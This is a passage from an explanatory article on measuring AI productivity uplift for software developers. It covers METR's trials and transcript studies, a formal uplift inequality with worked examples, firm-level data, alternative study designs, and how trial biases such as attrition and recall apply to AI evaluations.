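METR calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made its staff, for several reasons:

- People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their work.
- Some of the work was not worth doing without AI. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight code changes.
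- METR's staff specialise, so they would often have been faster without AI than the judge's typical engineer.
- The judge usually gave longer times than people did. METR had only 34 human estimates to check it against, and the judge was typically within a factor of two or three of them.

The person with the largest savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials had developers report each task separately, so they may have missed some of the benefit. But the extra tasks people run in parallel may be less valuable.

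### Why the two results do not bracket the truth

The lower bound from the trial and the upper bound from the transcripts cannot safely be combined into a range for the true speedup. An 18% reduction in task time means working about 1.2 times as fast, so the range would run from 1.2 to 13. Even if it were valid, a range that wide would be of little use.

There is a real mathematical result behind the idea. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model a person who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to get the most value from it. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI increases what the person achieves. Under the model's assumptions:

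uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are those the person would do without AI, and new tasks are those the person chooses once AI is available. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time needed for code, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code. The old tasks would take six hours with AI, so the uplift on them is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift on them is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5.

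If doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, the uplift in value must lie between these two figures. With AI, the engineer could have done a third more of the old mix, so the new mix must be worth at least that much. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix but preferred the old one, so the new mix is worth at most 1.5 times as much. If value is the square root of documents × pieces of code, the uplift is 1.41. The gap between the lower and upper figures widens as AI gets better. If code took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the lower figure would be 1.67, the uplift in value 2.24 and the upper figure 3.

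METR's trial and transcripts don't match the two ends of this inequality. Developers in the trial chose their tasks knowing that AI existed, then withheld some of those it would help most, so the tasks they submitted match neither their old work nor their new work. The transcripts cover only the part of the new work that involved Claude Code. The two studies also had different participants, so an upper limit for seven METR employees does not apply to open-source developers.

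The inequality can fail because it depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and dividing their time accordingly. The first trial gives good reason to doubt that they do, and METR acknowledges that the order could even reverse.

### Other records

Researchers who use records of code output don't have to guess how long work would have taken without AI, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code to do the same job. If its code were 1.83 times as long, a more detailed version of the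 model would put the gain at a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compares the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that haven't yet, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes fixed differences between firms, but not confounding from firms adopting AI just as they start to grow for other reasons. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. A trial that times single tasks could miss such delays elsewhere in a company.

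Outsiders also can't check the most useful records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way.

### Better designs

After the second trial, METR listed six ways to continue the research. Each removes some biases and adds or leaves others.

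| Design | What it improves | What it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer refusals and unfinished tasks | A short, closely watched period may not resemble normal work |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for all tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals, and a less precise result |
| Giving everyone the same fixed task | Developers can't choose the tasks | Spectrum bias, because one task can't represent a whole job |
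| Observational data | Nobody has to give up AI | Confounding by indication |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and nobody has to give up AI | Recall and response bias |
| Testing agents on their own | No developers to recruit or keep | Doesn't measure how much the agents help people |

METR has since tried the fixed-task design in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

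Everyone had a capable AI tool, so people had much less reason to refuse or drop out. But the figure of 1.8 compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI. It also comes from a single task that may suit Fable 5 unusually well.

Trials could reduce refusals by assigning fewer tasks to be done without AI. If developers had a 90% chance of being allowed AI instead of 50%, they would probably submit more of their difficult tasks. The margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide for the same number of tasks, which seems acceptable if selection is the larger problem. Researchers should also ask developers to list the tasks they withhold, with forecasts, to learn how much is missing.

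### Verdicts on the entries

Volunteer bias applies unchanged to developers who refuse to join a trial.

Selection before randomisation fits the Catalogue's broad definition of ascertainment bias, which also applies unchanged to AI trials. Researchers can prevent it by drawing tasks at random from everything a developer plans to do, if the developer agrees to do the tasks drawn.

Attrition bias carries over unchanged, with unfinished tasks in place of patients who leave a trial.

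Adherence bias carries over unchanged too, and researchers should compare tasks by whether AI was allowed, not by whether developers used it.

Recall bias also affects AI evaluations, but in a different form. Developers who estimate how much time AI saved them have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it, so better records of what happened can't replace a comparison group.

When developers misreport their time, the result is a form of misclassification bias in which the error is in a quantity instead of a category. When agents work in parallel, researchers can avoid this bias by measuring everything a developer finishes in a week instead of timing each task.
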